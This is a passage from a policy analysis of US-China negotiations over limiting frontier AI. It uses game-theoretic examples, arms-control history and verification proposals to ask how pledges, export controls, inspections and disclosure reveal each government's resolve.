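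This difference weakens any penalty for breaking the pledge, since nobody can show that a government has broken a promise whose content is in dispute. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A commander could also comply in form only. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a human to choose from. An officer who approves the software's recommendation within seconds is formally involved in the decision, though the software may have made it.

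A strict version of the pledge would have required a sacrifice, and so would have been more informative. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, describes the US Department of War as moving aggressively to field AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A government that accepted slower decisions to reduce the risk of error would give up something it wanted. But the published wording is loose enough for both armies to continue as they are.

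Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American developers needed to keep their lead, so the agreement is poor evidence that Washington would accept a limit on frontier AI. He also listed it among the trip's main achievements, and wanting an achievement to bring home would be reason enough to announce it.

### Export controls and company pauses

Trump had been blunter in September, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These remarks are also cheap talk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that puts the American lead at only about seven months.

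Chip export controls look like better evidence because American firms lose business under them. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

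However, export controls also help the United States win the race. In the 100-point example, suppose controls raise the American chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, which adds 5 points, but lost sales and retaliation take away 3. The value of racing then rises from 30 to 32 points for the ordinary government and from 45 to 47 for the resolved one. Both gain 2 points by imposing controls, so Beijing cannot tell from the controls which one it faces. It may learn something about whether Washington expects an agreement soon, because a better chance of winning is valuable only while the race continues. A government that expected to sign a limit within months would have less reason to impose controls.

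Beijing also has to judge whose resolve the controls reflect. According to The Straits Times, officials there think divisions within the Trump administration are driving the latest controls. Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary, but any cabinet member would do so even if the differences were real. If one department pushed the controls through, they are evidence of its influence more than of how much danger Trump would accept. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional.

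China's response is just as hard to interpret. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own. Going without better chips is a sacrifice, which Beijing might accept because it is ready for a long race or, equally, because it fears that Washington will cut off the supply again. If China held back from retaliating over minerals, it might just want to preserve the trade truce.

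An AI company that pauses its own training delays its products and loses ground to competitors, but the government did not choose the pause and does not bear most of those losses. A company might stop because it has found something dangerous, because a training run is failing, or because it fears lawsuits or regulators. The first reason would be evidence about the danger of AI, which could change what both governments want without revealing the resolve of either. Outsiders also have no reliable way to confirm that the training has stopped.

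Foreign officials may still treat the company's conduct as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's capabilities to American state power. A Chinese official with this view might mistake the company's pause for American restraint, and when the pause ended, conclude that Washington had broken a promise it never made. The government's response would be better evidence of American restraint. If it helped the company make up its losses, or required competitors to pause too, it would bear part of the loss itself.

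Company leaders' statements about what they would do are even weaker evidence. Finke reports that in early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Leaders risk little by offering to slow down if everyone else does when nobody expects that condition to be met.

### When knowing the other side does not end the dispute

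Even if a promise or signal revealed exactly how resolved a rival was, a commitment problem could still prevent a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that standard information models rest on the assumption that states would never fight if they knew everything about each other, which implies that a satisfied state always prefers to make whatever concession its rival requires.

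Powell's counterexample is Britain in the 1930s. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to find out what would satisfy Hitler, much as a screening proposer would. But as Britain became more confident that it knew Hitler's aims, it became less willing to meet them, so learning about its opponent brought war closer. Germany may still have been unsure whether Britain would fight. Powell accepts that this could explain the events of 1939, but finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive in the summer of 1940 this way.

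In Powell's account, the cause in such cases is often a large and rapid shift in power. The weaker side would have to promise not to use its future strength, and both sides know that it would have reason to break the promise. Let *B* be the total value in dispute, *L* what the side that is now stronger can secure by fighting, and *F* what the side that is now weaker can secure. Let *F*′ be what the weaker side will be able to secure next year, and δ the discount factor. A settlement is impossible if

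δ*F*′ − *F* > *B* − (*F* + *L*).

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the gain from settling instead of fighting.

In an AI example, suppose two countries divide a benefit of 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that any permanent yearly amount is worth ten times itself. Everyone knows that racing now is worth 0.45 a year to the leading country and 0.25 to the follower. Under a limit, the follower would catch up, and from next year racing would be worth 0.65 a year to it. The leader races because this shift, 0.9 × 6.5 − 2.5 = 3.35, is larger than the gain from settling, 10 − (2.5 + 4.5) = 3. Even if the follower gave up the entire benefit in the first year, it would insist on at least 0.65 a year after that. The leader would then get at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, less than the 4.5 it expects from racing.

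Neither country has private information here, so no costly signal could help, but a slower shift would. If the follower's position improved by 0.1 a year over four years, the shift in the first year would be only 0.65, well below 3. Powell's theory is about wars, in which one side can fix the outcome by force. The outcome of an AI race is less final, so his condition is only a rough guide.

Shifting power and private information can also occur together. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) models a war with both and shows that resolving uncertainty through fighting can prolong the war instead of ending it.

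The AI example can be changed to include both. The follower now offers the leader 0.60 a year, but the leader is unsure whether the follower would catch up. If it would not, the agreement is worth 6 to the leader. If it would, the leader gets 0.60 in the first year and at most 0.35 a year afterwards, or 3.75 in all. At a 50 percent chance of catching up, the agreement is worth 4.88 and racing is worth 4.5, so the leader signs. New intelligence about the follower would prevent the deal if it raised that chance to 80 percent, because the agreement would then be worth only 4.2.

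The lowest first offer the leader would accept also rises, from 0.53 a year to 0.71. Wolford and colleagues likewise find that a state's war aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong. A rival could mistake the leader's harder terms for greater resolve.

These results make the diplomatic record harder to interpret. Wolford and colleagues expect the patterns typical of a pure information problem or a pure commitment problem to appear only when the other problem is absent. If Washington and Beijing face both problems, their offers need not converge as they learn more. Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman (2020) model a government that is unsure of its opponent's strength, and find that improving its ability to commit or reducing its uncertainty may make war more likely.

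### Exit and review clauses

A right to leave can make an agreement acceptable to a government that fears a shift in power. In the last example, suppose the leader may withdraw during the first year, while racing from then on would still be worth 0.40 a year to it. If the follower starts to catch up, the leader withdraws and gets 0.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 instead of 3.75. With an 80 percent chance of the follower catching up, the agreement is worth 4.56, slightly more than racing, so the leader signs.

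Finke examined eight cases of earlier agreements, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, and found none that specified when the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. For a treaty between China and the NATO countries limiting training compute, he recommends a term of five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

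Any party could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wanted the parties to be able to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. About 28 percent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements are four months or shorter.

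Even four months could be too long if the danger came from another member. If the follower gained enough during the notice period to reduce the leader's value for racing from 0.40 to 0.38, the agreement would be worth 4.42 to the leader, and the leader would go back to refusing. The right notice period depends on how long a rival needs to gain a decisive advantage, and that time may shrink while the limit is in force.

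Signing an agreement that is easy to leave is less informative, because governments that intend to leave can sign too. But those governments have less reason to cheat, since they can leave openly, and their notice of withdrawal gives the other parties warning. A withdrawal clause will not prevent disputes over whether an exit is legitimate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has such a clause, but the United States and many other members do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

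Review after five years has its own drawbacks. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the final year preparing to race. The governments would also have to bargain again, and would again have reason to hide how much they fear a race. Because the limit ends unless the parties agree to extend it, the government that fears a race less could demand better terms for its consent.

Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's AI infrastructure, so parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Patell and Guest's objection applies here too, because a party that stands to gain the most from cheating may care the least about its reputation. A government could expect such an agreement to deter small violations and still fear a breakout that would make its rival dominant.

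### What weak promises can still do

Patell and Guest agree that private assurances are cheap talk, but they think diplomacy creates the contacts through which governments can later negotiate and monitor costlier commitments. Officials who meet regularly can also find out whether the other side believes their assurances, and may notice when its intentions change. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. CBS News' analysts considered these steps important despite the lack of a major breakthrough.

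Shared terms could make later promises more informative. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but that term does not limit what either army does. A common definition of a major military action would be more useful. If officials agreed, for example, that it included any missile strike on another country's territory, a government that let software order such a strike could no longer claim that the pledge did not apply.

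Trying to agree on a definition of human control that names specific decisions would be informative even if the attempt failed. Any government can endorse human control in general, but one that planned to automate a particular decision would resist including it in the definition. Its refusal would not prove that it had such a plan, because a government might also want to keep its military procedures secret.

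The incident channel could work in a similar way. A routine message through it would reveal little. But a government would embarrass itself, and might expose a weakness, by admitting that one of its AI systems had escaped control, so a rival would have good reason to believe the report.

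## When verification shortens talks and when it prolongs them

Verification can show whether a government is keeping to a limit on frontier AI, so that the other side need not rely only on its word, but it does not directly show how long that government would have held out for better terms. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre ran no forbidden training would find the same thing whether the government had signed eagerly or reluctantly. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise treats whether the two sides are open to a deal as a question that comes before how to enforce one.

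Verification can shorten talks by making cheating easier to detect, which lets governments sign agreements they would otherwise be afraid to sign. But inspectors may also learn secrets unrelated to the limit, and a government may refuse a deal to protect them. Verification can also prolong talks because its procedures have to be negotiated. Governments must agree on how many visits to allow, to which sites and with how much notice, and they can hide their bottom line on these terms as on any others. The dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year was partly of this kind.

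### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. It divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would check the computing a country declares by confirming that developers trained their models as claimed and that the models pass any tests the agreement requires. They would rule out undeclared computing by accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure that nobody had hidden other data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

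Inspectors could check a cap on training compute by counting the chips in a data centre, estimating from its power use how much computation the chips performed, and comparing that estimate with the training records. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
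|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common, but buyers may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
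| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, while secure computers rerun parts of the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready, but depends on how many people know of the cheating and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but some people lie well |
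| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Needs no consent from the other side, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

Governments could start soonest with the layers that rely on people, because these need no new technology. These layers may also be the easiest to defeat, since a state planning to cheat would choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect that states could evade the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Baker and colleagues' survey is a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it has not been formally peer reviewed.

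Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. This objection is strongest against agreements about how AI systems behave, and a cap on training compute avoids part of it because chips and electricity are physical. But such a cap might miss the danger because, as Daley notes, some models gain new abilities when they use more computation to answer a question, with no new training run for inspectors to find.

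Fearon's reasoning about enforcement implies that the state of current verification methods could by itself explain a lack of serious talks. If so, a government's spending on research into better methods would be stronger evidence that it wants a limit than its complaints about verification.

### Why an effective check may be unacceptable

Even if the devices worked, governments might reject them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that might monitor it. In each period, the inspected state can pay a cost *k* for a chance λ of gaining the forbidden capability. If the attempt fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Let *S* be the total gain to the two states from having a deal, *W* what the inspected state could secure once it had the capability, *V* what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ the discount factor.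 A deal can deter cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right side is what the inspected state expects to gain by cheating. The left side is what it expects to lose, because its rival can offer it up to *S* for complying and withdraw the reward if it discovers the attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement because it holds only if τ is high enough.

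Under a deal with inspections, the inspecting state must also not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. Formally, what the inspecting state could get by exploiting its access, plus what the inspected state could get by closing its sites and arming, must not exceed the total value in dispute.

If inspections revealed nothing useful to a rival, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Each side could allow full access, so its rival would learn of a breakout at once and could respond just as it would in an open race. Both sides would therefore do better to agree and save the resources a race would use. A deal fails when verifying compliance requires more access than a side can allow without endangering its security.

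A simplified version of the 100-point example shows how the two requirements compete. Racing is worth 30 points to each government, so a deal gives them 40 points more to share than a race would. Suppose that an undetected breakout guarantees victory, which is worth 100 − 20 = 80 points, and that a cheater discovered in time goes back to 30. The inspected government then needs at least 30 + 50(1 − τ) from a deal. If inspections reveal secrets worth *e* points to the other government in a race, that government needs at least 30 + *e*. The two amounts fit within 100 only if

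50(1 − τ) + *e* ≤ 40.

If both governments are resolved and each values racing at 45, a deal adds only 10 points, so the sum on the left must be no more than 10. The table uses invented figures for the effects of different kinds of monitoring.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a breakout in time | Remaining temptation | Value of exposed secrets | Total | Ordinary governments (at most 40) | Resolved governments (at most 10) |
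|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 10% | 45 | 0 | 45 | No deal | No deal |
| Chip counts at declared sites | 60% | 20 | 5 | 25 | Deal possible | No deal |
| Full access to training records | 90% | 5 | 20 | 25 | Deal possible | No deal |
| Access to any site at any time | 100% | 0 | 45 | 45 | No deal | No deal |
| Automated check of records that reports only compliance | 90% | 5 | 3 | 8 | Deal possible | Deal possible |

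Resolved governments gain less from a deal, so they will tolerate less exposure to get one. A government that does not know its rival's resolve therefore cannot know how much inspection the rival would accept. If the rival refuses access, it may have valuable secrets, little need for a deal, or a plan to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out private information about resolve. Both states know all the values, and the only hidden fact is whether the inspected state is arming. The model can show whether a deal exists but not how long two governments would take to find it.

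### What happened in earlier arms races

Iraq's conduct before the 2003 war shows how easily a rival can misread a refusal of inspections. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did this because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence of active programmes, but they presumed Iraq was hiding weapons work because it had done so before.

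Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

A government with a weak AI programme would have the same reason to resist inspection as Britain had. In the earlier example of hidden capability, a proposer that knew the receiver was weak would rather race than offer it 0.40, so an inspection that exposed the weakness could destroy the deal. Such a government would resist inspection even if it intended to comply.

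Cold War officials recognised the conflict between the two requirements. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes a 1951 CIA estimate that called limiting American risks and compelling Soviet openness "largely contradictory" objectives. American negotiators sometimes exploited this conflict by proposing inspections that their own government would not have accepted. They expected Moscow to refuse, which would give them the moral high ground and could make the Soviet Union look like the only obstacle to a deal that neither side wanted.

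In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile and bomber forces. The Soviet Union refused American requests for inspections, but American officials had also privately decided that they did not want inspectors in some of their own factories. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the later success of SALT I, which needed no inspectors. The agreement limited launchers, such as silos and submarines, because satellites could not reliably count missiles.

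Better satellites may not have been the only reason, however. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, so Moscow had good reason to refuse even without inspections (see appendix). In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute part of the change to the rockets. By the 1970s, military missiles in underground silos looked very different from civilian space rockets, which made violations easier to recognise.

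The INF talks provide better evidence about timing. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. As a treaty came closer, American officials began to think about Soviet inspectors touring American factories. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, mocking it because it would have let inspectors into a cereal plant, and the CIA recommended dropping all on-site inspections.

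From 1986, the Americans developed a narrower plan to monitor the exit of a single Soviet missile factory. The factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside, but a sensor could tell them apart without revealing the SS-25's technical details. Even with a workable method, verification was the main dispute left in November 1987, less than a month before the INF Treaty was complete. Coe and Vaynman conclude that verification delayed the treaty after the other terms were settled.

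Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk of inspections. In August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, told the Politburo that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would see how weak and disorganised they were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think the military was hiding incompetence more than useful secrets. Inspections became more acceptable partly because different people were judging the danger, a change that a new sensor alone could not have produced.

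### How AI compares with other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors need closer access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When integration is high, the same access exposes more unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

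Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies over 29 periods. They found that states failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the "dead zone", including drones and cyber weapons. Technologies in this zone have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and they are widely integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but they are few and separate, so states have been able to accept intensive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe excluded parts of weapons, such as microprocessors, so their data do not cover AI chips directly.

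Frontier AI is highly integrated, since a single data centre may serve businesses, researchers and the army. But under a cap on all large training runs, inspectors would only have to tell large runs from small ones, not military runs from civilian ones. This is easier because a large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The dead zone is therefore a bigger problem for a ban on military AI than for a cap on training compute.

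Inspections would also pose unequal risks to China and the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose more in a state that censors its press and uses the inspected sites for military work, because outsiders already know less about it. By this reasoning, China may have more secrets to lose than the United States, though American companies, if they are ahead, may have more valuable training methods to protect.

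### When better monitoring improves spying

Daley argues that technical progress can make verification harder to accept, because a system that searches records for forbidden training can also search them for other secrets. Repeated reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI, so a government would have to decide what to release without knowing what future systems could learn from it.

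Suppose, in the example above, that better analysis raises the chance of catching a breakout through chip counts from 60 to 80 percent. The remaining temptation falls from 20 points to 10. But if the same analysis raises the value of the exposed secrets from 5 points to 20, the total of the two rises from 25 to 30, leaving less room for a deal even though the monitoring is better at catching cheats.

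Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use this doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Each round could add months to the talks, and a government that simply wants better terms could cite either spying or doubts about compliance as a reason to wait.

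But Daley does not show that such a cycle would continue until the talks failed. The INF negotiators escaped a similar cycle because the Americans reduced their demands once they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Reciprocity will do less to limit demands for access if one side has much more to hide, or if the people making the demands want the talks to fail.

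Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition matters mainly because inspections can reveal information a rival could use. If inspections revealed nothing useful, the two governments could satisfy even their most suspicious officials by agreeing to as much access as those officials wanted. This view may underestimate opponents who dislike the agreement itself, since they could find another objection once nobody doubted the monitoring.

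### Narrow checks and joint tests

The INF sensor worked because it showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type and revealed little else. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device from the same treaty, which distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones by the neutrons they gave off. Daley wants AI monitoring systems to have a property he calls filterability, meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side confirm what they collected, kept and passed on.

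Recent research on minimal disclosure has shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a complete system could withstand a hostile state. Even the INF treaty's narrow check led to disputes. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

Governments can also have their experts test verification methods together before they negotiate a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international seismic monitoring body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its history does not show that this work caused the agreement or made it come sooner.

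AI changes too quickly for a long test programme. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that governments could revise as the technology changed, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and government agencies would test what each verification method detects, what sensitive information it leaks, and how quickly it gives warning. They would agree beforehand which kinds of cheating to simulate, and independent teams would repeat the tests. Governments could begin this work without revealing how much they wanted a limit.

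Joint tests might provide indirect evidence about resolve. If experts from both countries agreed that a device revealed almost nothing except compliance, a government that still refused it could not easily cite the risk of spying. It would more likely be holding out for better terms or protecting its freedom to cheat. But a government could also delay by asking for another round of tests whenever the results removed an objection.

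### How long a verified pause could last

Gan's model shows how the cost and speed of monitoring might determine how long a pause can hold. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their systems for 36 months. The leader's response window is the time the follower would need to catch up in secret. It shrinks as chips accumulate, from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

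Before paying for monitoring, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a breakout that its rival doesn't answer. Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would detect continuing cheating, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a cheater escapes detection for the whole window is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Complying is worth at least as much as cheating if

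2.5 ≥ 1.0(1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) + 3.2e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, or *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Monitoring at level *m* costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from avoiding the race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. At that level, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months to deter cheating. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

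| Case | Time the follower must need to catch up | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Base example | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | None |
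| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 months, but it needs only 4.4 | None |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and so more valuable, which leaves less to gain by cheating. Halving the monitoring cost lets the countries afford more monitoring as the window shrinks. With the cost halved, the model stops applying at month 31.8, when a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before the planned restart. Cheaper monitoring also makes a pause possible between two countries with equal compute if one is still six months behind.

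These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without data to support them. The dates also change greatly with the assumptions. In one alternative calculation, the chance of catastrophe in an unrestricted race is 80 percent. The leader would then at first prefer to keep waiting rather than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

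The model also sets a modest standard for deterrence, requiring only that cheating bring no gain on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still escape detection 68 percent of the time, but the cheater's losses if caught are large enough to meet that standard. Governments that plan for the worst case, as Nelson found arms control negotiators tend to do, would probably insist on more monitoring and so end cooperation earlier.

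Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm transparency does to security, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's argument. Suppose each country loses another 0.5 from exposed secrets, whether or not anyone cheats. Each can then spend at most 1.0 on monitoring, so the window must be at least 10.3 months, and cooperation ends before month six. If the loss is 0.75, the window must be at least 13.8 months, and the pause cannot start. A monitoring method that uses fewer resources but exposes more secrets could therefore shorten the pause instead of extending it.

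### Routes to a faster or slower agreement

Even verification that both sides can accept may make them bargain longer. Fearon found that states hold out longer for terms they expect to last, and good verification should make an agreement more durable. In the earlier attrition example, with a discount rate of 5 percent, the governments would take about 1.7 years to reach an unverified agreement that would last 20 years on average before they had to bargain again. If verification made the agreement permanent, they would take 3.3 years.

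The result depends on what would happen after an unverified agreement broke down. If the governments then raced forever, they would take 3.3 years to reach a deal with or without verification, because a more durable agreement would increase the loss from delay and the gain from better terms in the same proportion.

| What verification does | Likely effect on talks | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
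| Detects cheating before it becomes decisive | Makes agreement possible sooner | Fear of cheating is the main obstacle |
| Works from outside the other country | Avoids a dispute over access | Satellites or spies can count what the agreement limits, as with launchers in SALT I |
| Exposes unrelated secrets | Slows or prevents agreement | The inspected sites also do military or commercially sensitive work |
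| Reveals that a programme is weak | Makes the weaker side resist inspections | Its rival would rather race than keep the terms it had offered |
| Adds terms to negotiate | Delays agreement | The sides have settled the limits but not the inspections, as in the last weeks of the INF talks |
| Gives governments a plausible reason to refuse | Hides whether they are holding out for better terms | Nobody has tested how much the proposed methods reveal |
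| Brings experts together for joint tests | Speeds agreement, unless a government keeps asking for more tests | The sides disagree about what the methods can detect or what they leak |
| Needs strengthening as the response window shrinks | Reopens bargaining during the agreement | Chips keep accumulating during a pause, as in Gan's model |
| Makes an agreement more durable | Can prolong bargaining over its terms | The governments would otherwise expect to renegotiate before long |

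## What disclosure before an agreement reveals, and who gains from it

Treaty inspectors check compliance with limits that governments have already accepted. Before there is a treaty, governments have to rely on disclosure, meaning whatever a government or developer reveals outside an agreement's checks. For example, a company might publish its safety tests, or a government might warn another that an AI system had escaped control. A rival can learn a good deal about a country's AI systems this way, but much less about its resolve.

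### What a government can prove

A government can let foreign experts count the chips in a data centre or repeat a safety test, and it can hand over the computer logs from an incident, but it has no comparable way to prove its resolve. Even a secret memo setting out the worst terms a president would accept proves little, because the president's staff could have written it for the rival to read.

Proof of other facts can make resolve easier to infer, though. In an earlier example, a resolved government, one that expected to win the race, and one that doubted the danger all refused the same offer. If Washington still refused after seeing convincing evidence that it was unlikely to win and that the danger was real, Beijing could conclude that it was resolved. Real evidence would be more open to dispute, so a refusal would only suggest resolve.

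Revealing evidence of danger can also benefit the government that reveals it. Suppose American tests put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent while Beijing still believes it is 2.5 percent. If the two are in an even race for 100 points, and each would give up 2 points to avoid each percentage point of risk, racing is worth 30 points to Washington and 45 to Beijing, so Washington can get at most 55 from a deal. If Washington convinces Beijing of the danger, racing is worth only 30 to Beijing too, and Washington can get up to 70. A government may therefore want to publicise evidence that would also frighten its rival, while hiding how much it would concede to avoid the danger.

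Unfortunately, evidence that a model is dangerous often also reveals its capabilities. A test showing that a model can break into a well-defended network is a warning, but it also shows a rival what the model can do.

### Why silence can be revealing

If governments can prove their strength, a rival may assume that those that stay silent are weak. Economists call the result unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Milgrom and Grossman.

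Suppose racing could be worth anything from 25 to 45 points to a government, with every value equally likely, and its rival offers what it expects that value to be. A silent government would get the average, 35, so any government with a value above 35 proves it to get more. The rival then knows that a silent government's value is at most 35 and offers only 30. Governments with values above 30 now have reason to disclose too, which lowers the offer to 27.5, and this continues until only a government with a value of 25 gains nothing by disclosing. The rival can therefore infer that a silent government has the lowest value.

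The process stops early if a government loses something by disclosing its strength, such as trade secrets. If the loss is 6 points, a government gains by disclosing only when racing is worth more than 37 points to it. Governments that value racing less stay silent and get 31 points, the average of the values between 25 and 37. If the loss is 10 points or more, no government discloses.

Disclosure also stops early if the rival is unsure whether a government has anything to disclose. Suppose half of all governments have no proof to offer, perhaps because their companies have not told them enough, so silence is less suspicious. Governments with proof that racing is worth more than about 33 to them disclose it, while those with worse news stay silent and can't be told apart from governments without proof. A law requiring companies to report to the government would remove the excuse of having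 no proof, which gives a weak government a reason not to pass one.

### Disclosure on condition

A government may also stay silent because proving its strength would expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. One could prove its army's strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack, so a strong country keeps them out. If its rival thinks it is probably weak, the rival makes an offer too low for the strong country to accept, and they fight.

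An AI version can use the earlier example of hidden capability, with values in points out of 100. If the receiver's programme is strong, racing is worth 40 to the receiver and 45 to the proposer. If it is weak, racing is worth 25 to the receiver and 65 to the proposer. The proposer thinks the programme is probably weak, so it will not offer 40 without proof. A strong receiver could prove its strength by opening its data centres, but visitors would find a security flaw that the proposer could exploit. Racing would then be worth 30 to the receiver and 55 to the proposer. The proposer could offer as little as 30, so the receiver keeps its data centres closed and both race.

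The two governments could avoid this if they made binding commitments before the visit. The proposer would promise never to use the flaw, and to accept terms that give the receiver 45 if its programme is strong and 30 if it is weak. The receiver would promise to open its data centres only to a proposer bound by that promise. If the receiver is strong, it then gets 45 instead of 40, and the proposer gets 55 instead of 45. If the receiver is weak, it gets 30 instead of 25, and the proposer gets 70 instead of 65. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets.

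The proof assumes that each party can read the others' commitments and be certain that they are binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind computer programs that inspect each other's source code, and they acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems can do this. Washington could promise to ignore a flaw in a Chinese data centre, but it could not prove that its intelligence agencies would keep the promise. The parties would also still have to agree on terms. With a strong receiver, either an even split or a split of 45 and 55 would be better for both governments than racing, so they could still hold out over which to choose.

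Governments can approximate conditional disclosure by taking turns. If each reveals information worth 1 point and waits for the other to reciprocate before revealing more, neither can lose more than 1 point if the other stops. This works for a long series of test results, but not for a security flaw, which cannot be revealed in parts.

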